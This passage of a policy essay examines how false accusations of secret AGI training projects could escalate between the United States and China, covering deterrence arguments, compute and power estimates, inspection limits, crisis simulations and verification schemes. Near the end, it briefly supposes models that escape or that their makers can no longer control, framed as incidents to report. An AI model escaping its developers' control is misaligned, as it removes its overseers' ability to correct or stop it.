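Stokes also questions the premise that makes MAIM seem necessary. He argues that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, because a state would still have to turn it into wealth, weapons or influence at a reasonable cost, and might fail. Hendrycks and Khoja would answer that no government can stake its survival on a rival's failure. But states could try to make that failure more likely by preparing to withstand a rival's AGI.

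Frelinger and Karl Mueller, one of the RAND critics of MAIM, propose roughly this in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026). The United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop defences against new AI-enabled weapons, so that it could avoid disaster whatever course the technology took. It would not try to win the race or slow it. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr, another of the critics, likewise prefers mutual restraint, assurance and resilience to threats of preventive war.

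Resilience would also reduce the danger of acting on a false alarm. In the earlier example, a rival's superintelligence would do 1,000 units of harm, so a 5% suspicion was enough to justify sabotage that would do 50. If better defences cut the harm from the superintelligence to 200, the suspicion would have to reach 25%. Neither the chip stockpile, at 9%, nor the double-counted evidence, at 23%, would then justify sabotage. It is doubtful that any defence could reduce the harm from a true superintelligence this much, which is the best argument for keeping some threat of sabotage in reserve.

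By contrast, Sarah Kreps argues in Perry World House's collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that accelerating AGI development could make relations between the powers more stable by bringing clarity. Faster progress might shorten the period in which governments have to guess, but it would also leave them less time to check each guess. In the earlier calculation, a government attacks when it has no time to check.

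## How a false accusation of a secret AGI project could escalate

As of December 2026, no agreement between the United States and China limits AGI development, so neither can yet accuse the other of breaking one. When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, the two governments announced eight outcomes, which Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists in full. They agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for AI incidents, but accepted no limit on what either country may build. In November, President Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders that he opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Any account of how such an accusation would escalate is therefore hypothetical, though some of the conditions for escalation already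 exist.

### Claims that ran ahead of the evidence

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Commissioner Jacob Helberg told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI. The journalist Garrison Lovely went through the commission's 793-page report and found only a few references to AGI, all in the passages urging the United States to race. He concluded that the report contained no evidence for Helberg's claim.

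The claim could still have been true. Commissioners may have known things they could not publish, and specialists still disagree about China's aims. No one was accusing China of breaking a promise, either. But a Chinese analyst who read the recommendation had better evidence that the United States was racing than the commission had offered that China was. A year later, Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a programme to use AI in scientific research, with an order that compared its urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project. If the two countries had already accepted a limit, the analyst could have cited the recommendation and the order as signs that the United States was breaking it.

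A weak claim can also lead a government to prepare to use force. Earlier in 2026, the American military nearly boarded a Chinese ship in the Middle East, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), which relays a CNN report. An analyst had mistaken ordinary cargo for components related to nuclear weapons in an intelligence report prepared with the help of AI. American forces were getting ready to intercept the ship. CNN relied on four anonymous sources, so the details are uncertain, but a false accusation of a secret AGI project could escalate in a similar way if a government mistook ordinary activity for a threat.

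### One data centre in six steps

Suppose the United States and China have each promised not to train any AI system with more than a set amount of computation. An American company that keeps to this limit then builds a one-gigawatt data centre to run its chatbot and coding tools for hundreds of millions of customers.

1. Chinese intelligence notices the chip orders and the new power plant. Several of the company's best-known researchers have stopped publishing, and its chief executive has mentioned a stronger model that the company has not released.
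2. Beijing privately accuses Washington of hiding a forbidden training run. Washington asks the company, which denies it, and passes the denial on. The company refuses to let foreign inspectors in.
3. Chinese hackers disable the cooling system. Thousands of chips overheat, and hospitals and banks that depend on the company's services lose them for weeks.
4. Washington has by now confirmed that the site was serving customers. It sees an unprovoked attack on civilian infrastructure by a government to which it had told the truth.
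5. American hackers shut down several Chinese data centres.
6. Beijing concludes that the United States would never have reacted so strongly over a chatbot. It resumes large training runs for its own safety, and Washington follows.

The second step has a difficulty that the older cases lacked, because Washington would not automatically know what a private company was training, whereas North Korea's government knew what was in its tunnels at Kumchang-ri. If the company had deceived its own government, the American denial would be sincere but wrong. Beijing can work this out too, so it would give the denial weight only if it believed that American officials actually supervised the company. Domestic inspections could therefore help a government convince other countries that an accusation is false.

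### What outsiders could see

None of the four signs in the first step distinguishes a hidden project from a popular product:

| Sign | What outsiders can estimate | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Chip purchases | The most computing the buyer could do | A successful service needs as many chips as a large training run |
| Power use | Roughly how many chips are running | Customers in many time zones keep them busy day and night |
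| Silent researchers | Who stopped publishing, and when | Trade secrecy, or a change of job |
| Unreleased models | Sometimes a rough idea of ability, from leaks and hints | Safety testing, running costs or commercial timing |

Power is the easiest to turn into a number. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates the power of data centres from building permits and from satellite photographs of their cooling equipment. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, needs about 1.4 kilowatts with its share of the servers and cooling, so one gigawatt would run about 700,000 of them. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, then over 90 days (7.8 million seconds) the site could perform

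700,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 2 × 10²⁷ operations.

That is about a hundred times Epoch's estimate of what OpenAI used to train GPT-4. The same chips could instead spend those 90 days answering users' questions. If each request takes roughly 10¹⁵ operations, 500 million people making about 50 requests a day would keep all the chips busy. Beijing can therefore estimate the site's computing capacity from its power supply, but can't tell whether the chips are training a model or answering questions.

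Closely monitoring the power demand would help a little. In a large training run, thousands of chips compute and pause together, so power demand jumps within seconds, whereas the power used to serve customers rises and falls more smoothly with the time of day. But companies now do much of their training by having a model produce huge numbers of answers and rewarding the good ones, which from outside looks a lot like serving customers.

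In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped publishing work on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin that the Allies must be building a bomb. He was right, and the silence was good evidence because physicists at the time normally published their results. Silence from an AI company is weaker evidence of a secret project, because AI companies keep many of their best methods secret for commercial reasons. If 90% of laboratories with a forbidden project go quiet, and 60% of those without one do too, then a laboratory's silence should raise the estimated chance that it has such a project from 2% to only about 3%.

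### Why the accused could not simply open the doors

The company would have good reasons to refuse a Chinese inspection even if it had nothing to hide, although an inspection is the obvious way to answer the accusation.

An inspector with full access could leave with a copy of a trained model, the product of years of work, because the model is a file. At one byte per parameter, a trillion-parameter model takes up one terabyte, which fits on a drive the size of a matchbox. Even without the model, the code would reveal the company's methods. A tour of the hardware would show where the cooling and power lines run, and the visitors would come from the government most likely to attack them.

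An inspection that found no violation would also go out of date quickly. At Kumchang-ri, American experts could measure the cavern and be confident that nobody would reshape it overnight, but a data centre's operator can load different software within hours of the inspectors' departure, on chips that look the same. Inspectors also could not be sure what a model can do by reading its code, because its abilities come mostly from training and show up only in testing.

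The accused company tightens its security. It screens its staff, bans visitors, disconnects its most valuable systems from the internet and moves some of them to an undisclosed site. To the Chinese analysts who recently accused it, the company appears to be hiding a project. But this reaction is weak evidence of guilt, because the accusation itself gave the company a reason to hide, just as sabotage gives a state a reason to fortify its data centres.

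Analysts could learn somewhat more from the timing of the precautions. If the company had planned the second site and the staff screening before it was accused, those plans could not be a reaction to the accusation, and analysts could ask what else explained them. Precautions that began the week after the accusation provide hardly any information. Unfortunately, analysts notice these later precautions most, because by then they are watching closely.

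### A failure that looks like sabotage

The sequence could also begin without a strike. Suppose Beijing makes its accusation and then does nothing, and a month later a fire destroys part of the American site. Washington blames China, because it has read Chinese articles about disabling such places and knows that China suspected this one.

Large AI systems break down often. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training on about 16,000 chips, or roughly one every three hours. Meta attributed about 78% of them to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. Most such interruptions are minor, and engineers restart the job. But an attacker could hide small acts of sabotage among so many faults, and a frightened government could mistake any ordinary fault for sabotage.

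Serious failures are rarer, but a country with many data centres will have them regularly. If 100 large sites each have a 2% chance of a serious accident in a given year, the chance that at least one fails in the month after an accusation is about 15%. This is the relevant figure, because analysts in Washington would blame China for a fire at any of the 100 sites. If they instead calculated the chance of a fire that month at the particular site that burned, they would get about one in 600, and a coincidence would look almost impossible.

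China would then have to show that it had not broken into a network it may well have been spying on. Its hackers might have entered only to find out whether the project existed, but any code they left behind could look like preparation for an attack, and the fire may have destroyed the logs that would settle the matter. Each government would now face a false accusation, one about a training run and the other about a fire.

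### When a strike looks worthwhile

Whether Beijing strikes at the third step depends on how sure it is and on what it thinks a mistake would cost. Let p be the probability that the site is hiding a forbidden project. Let W be the cost to the accuser of a wrongful strike, and M the net loss that a rightful strike averts, after subtracting what that strike costs. Striking is better than doing nothing if

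p × M > (1 − p) × W, which is the same as p > W / (W + M).

In this illustration, M is 100. A government that expects the victim of a mistaken strike to complain but not hit back might put W at 10, while one that accounts for likely counter-retaliation might put it at 60. In both cases, the alarm is right 25% of the time, as in the earlier base-rate calculation.

| | Counter-retaliation ignored (W = 10) | Counter-retaliation counted (W = 60) |
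|---|---|---|
| Probability needed to justify a strike | 9% | 37.5% |
| Average result of striking at 25% | gain of 17.5 | loss of 20 |
| Decision | Strike | Hold back |

Both governments accept the same evidence and make the same calculation, differing only in what they expect an innocent rival to do. The turning point is when W equals a third of M, or about 33 here. An accuser that sees its own strike as limited and fair, as accusers tend to, will probably underestimate W, and this error could matter as much as misreading a satellite photograph.

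Counting retaliation does not always favor restraint, though. If M is 1,000 because a rival's superintelligence would be a catastrophe, the threshold drops to about 6% with W at 60. But anyone who counts that catastrophe should also count the worst outcome of a mistaken strike. A 5% chance of starting a war with a cost of 10,000 would add 500 to W and raise the threshold to about 36%. People who disagree about striking a suspected project are often each counting only one of these two disasters.

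The accuser could also ask for an inspection before it decides. Suppose that it starts at 25%, and that inspectors visit, find nothing and never mistake an ordinary site for a guilty one:

| Chance that inspectors would find a hidden project | Probability of guilt after a clean visit | Accuser with W = 10 | Accuser with W = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No visit | 25% | Strike | Hold back |
| 50% | 14% | Strike | Hold back |
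| 80% | 6% | Hold back | Hold back |
| 95% | 2% | Hold back | Hold back |

An inspection that finds nothing stops the more aggressive accuser from striking only if the inspectors would catch more than 70% of hidden projects. An inspection that would miss half of them might satisfy a government looking for a reason to wait, but not one that saw little downside to striking.

### What crisis games can add

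Nobody can observe how officials would behave in such a crisis, so the closest evidence comes from games. RAND has been running a series called Day After AGI. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes how participants face an acute crisis for American national or economic security that also signals movement toward a future transformed by AI. A simulated national security adviser guides their discussion.

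Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) ran the Robot Insurgency version four times for another *Infinite Potential* report. Participants played the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in a crisis, and recommended an American response. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) ran another version, Viral Uplift, ten times with 119 senior officials, analysts and specialists for a third *Infinite Potential* report. In that scenario, an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic. It comes closer to misattribution because a government might mistake an accidental release for an attack.

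These exercises are better suited to the first half of the six-step sequence than to the second. A committee of American officials can show what evidence an accuser asks for, whom it consults and how soon it wants to act, but not how the accused would respond, which is the stage at which a mistake becomes a spiral. A game about a false accusation also needs a separate team to play the accused, with players who know that they are innocent.

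In Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about the future of AI, rival players act as governments and AI companies. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games over four years. It finds that AI races are destabilising, that international cooperation is crucial to avoiding catastrophe, and that the interests of companies and governments are hard to align. The last finding is relevant to the American company that refused an inspection its government might have welcomed.

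However, their evidence is what the people running the games noticed, and people who build a game about the dangers of a race are likely to notice those dangers. The patterns also depend partly on the rules, since players will race if the game rewards them for getting ahead.

An experiment could do better by randomising whether the suspected project exists and varying one thing at a time. For example, half of the games could give the accused a way to offer an inspection. If this cut the share of games with a strike from 50% to 25%, researchers would need about 58 games of each kind, or 116 altogether, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is nearly three times as many as the organisers of Intelligence Rising ran in four years. Senior officials have little time for games, so the study would probably have to use students or junior staff in most games, then check whether a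 few groups of experienced officials behaved differently.

### Checking an AI limit

Most verification proposals try to help the accused by letting it prove something without handing over its model. The most thorough plan is RAND's working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which covers AI work that uses thousands of advanced chips. It identifies six largely independent approaches. One relies on security features inside the chips, two on separate monitoring devices that inspectors would attach to them, and three on people, for example through programmes that protect whistleblowers. The paper concludes that states could "eventually" verify compliance this way, but much of the technology still needs research.

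The independence matters more than the number. Take six imaginary systems, each of which catches 80% of cheats and gives a false alarm for 5% of the innocent, and assume again that 2% of parties cheat. A great deal then depends on how many systems have to agree before anyone makes an accusation:

| Alarms required | Innocent parties accused | Cheats missed | Accusations that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
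| 1 of 6 | 26% | under 0.01% | 7% |
| 2 of 6 | 3.3% | 0.2% | 38% |
| 3 of 6 | 0.2% | 1.7% | 90% |

A government that reacts to any alarm will accuse a quarter of all innocent parties. If it waits for three alarms, nine in ten of its accusations will be right, and it will still miss fewer than one cheat in fifty. It would do worse in practice because the detection systems would share some weaknesses. For instance, a whistleblower may repeat a rumour that began with a misread sensor, and inspectors who know about one alarm may interpret the next instrument's readings differently, as the sonar operators did in the Gulf of Tonkin.

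Even the strictest row would produce many false accusations if a treaty covered many sites. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, drafted an agreement to prevent superintelligence under which states would monitor any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips. If this brought in 10,000 innocent sites, each with about a 0.2% chance of being falsely accused despite the use of three separate alarms, about 22 would be accused. If each site went through the checks once a year, there would be a false accusation every two or three weeks. A low threshold leaves fewer places to hide a secret project, but the signatories would need a routine and fairly friendly way of dealing with false accusations.

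Some technical checks already have measured error rates. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) developed one to detect a hacked server that smuggles out a model's parameters by hiding them in its answers. A verifier reruns the same requests and compares the results. In a test on a 30-billion-parameter model, the method slowed such a theft more than 200-fold, with a false-positive rate of 0.01%. Inspectors could use a similar comparison to confirm that a data centre was answering customers with the model it had declared.

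At a million comparisons a day, though, a 0.01% error rate means about 100 false flags. If the errors are independent, the daily count will usually stay close to 100, so inspectors could safely ignore anything below 150. But a software update might slightly change every server's answers at once, pushing the count into the thousands without any violation. The alarm rule therefore has to allow for errors that occur together, and the operator should probably announce updates beforehand.

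Another approach is to make a data centre physically unsuited to the training that the agreement forbids. Training a very large model requires fast connections among huge numbers of chips, whereas small groups of chips can handle customers' requests. A company could put slow links between the groups, and inspectors could check the cables without seeing any software. Rewiring the building would take weeks, so the inspectors' findings would stay valid for longer. But researchers keep finding ways to train models over slower connections, which will weaken this protection.

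All of these checks work at sites that inspectors know about, but they do not rule out an undeclared site, which was also the trouble in Iraq. The usual answer is to count chips, since only a few factories can make the best ones. If a country has ten million advanced chips and can account for 99% of them, the missing 100,000 could have broken down, been smuggled or been lost through bad bookkeeping. They could also be in a hidden building, where by the earlier arithmetic they could perform about 3 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, well over ten times what GPT-4 needed. Iraq similarly could not account for 25 bombs. Treaty members could avoid this problem by starting the records when chips leave the factory and agreeing in advance on how large a discrepancy is normal.

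### The dialogue and the incident channel

If verification is years away, the two governments would have to rely on talking, which they have begun to do. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) reports that they held their first AI dialogue in September as part of their trade negotiations. Xi and Trump then agreed on a further exchange in November and on the channel for incidents. Their militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on preventing crises and communicating during them.

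There appears to be no public report that the November session took place. On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the dialogue in Shenzhen would include sharing methods of testing models, and that the two sides would have a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents, according to the Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) mentions Xi's call for more coordination on AI safety, but not the dialogue or the channel. On 24 November, the Chinese news outlet Caixin still described the next session as scheduled for that month. The session may have taken place without publicity or been postponed.

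The channel's purpose is also unclear. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted after the September summit that nobody had explained which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. By mid-November, officials had not said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

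The best source on Chinese thinking is *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post by 玉渊谭天, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster. The post proposes that the two sides define what counts as a major risk, then agree on which incidents a country must report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens if it doesn't. Its examples are models that escape or that their makers can no longer control. Bessent also spoke of incidents. So the channel seems to be meant for countries to report their own accidents. Neither government has publicly said that either may use it to ask whether the other is hiding a project.

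Nothing forbids such a question, and Moscow and Washington used their hotline in 1967 for a crisis that its designers had not specifically foreseen. The channel might be very useful in the fire scenario, because Washington could report that it had lost a data centre and ask Beijing what it knew before anyone concluded that the cause was sabotage. Beijing could deny involvement within the hour and perhaps offer technical evidence. The denial alone would prove little, but evidence that investigators could check would help.

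The arrangement fits the original accusation less well, because there is no incident to report. The American company has built a data centre and its customers are using it. Washington would see no reason to send an alert, and an alert from Beijing would in effect be an accusation sent through a system intended for warnings.

A limit on AGI would also make honest reporting more dangerous. Suppose an American model that complies with the limit escapes its developers' control, and Washington tells Beijing, as it has promised to. Chinese analysts who already suspect a forbidden project may take the report as a confession, since a model that could escape sounds more capable than the limit allows. American officials would foresee that reaction and might keep quiet. If the news leaked later, their silence would look even worse than the accident. The two governments could reduce this danger by agreeing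 that a prompt report is not evidence of a violation, and that the reporting country can show the model's training records to a small joint team.

To handle accusations, the parties would need something more like the Kumchang-ri agreement, with a right to ask about a particular site, a deadline for an answer and a description of what a visitor may measure. The accuser would also have to promise not to attack during the inquiry. Officials would find that promise hard to keep if they thought the suspected project was days from success, but they would at least have to state how long they believed they could wait.

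In Shenzhen, Trump and Xi agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This should prevent an automated system from responding to a false alarm by itself. But humans made the decisions in the Gulf of Tonkin and in Iraq, and a secret cyberattack on a cooling system might not count as a major military operation. That same week, the United States tightened its restrictions on advanced chips for China, including chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries. China is trying to build its own chips instead, and the more it succeeds, the less American officials will be able to learn about its computing power from American companies' sales.
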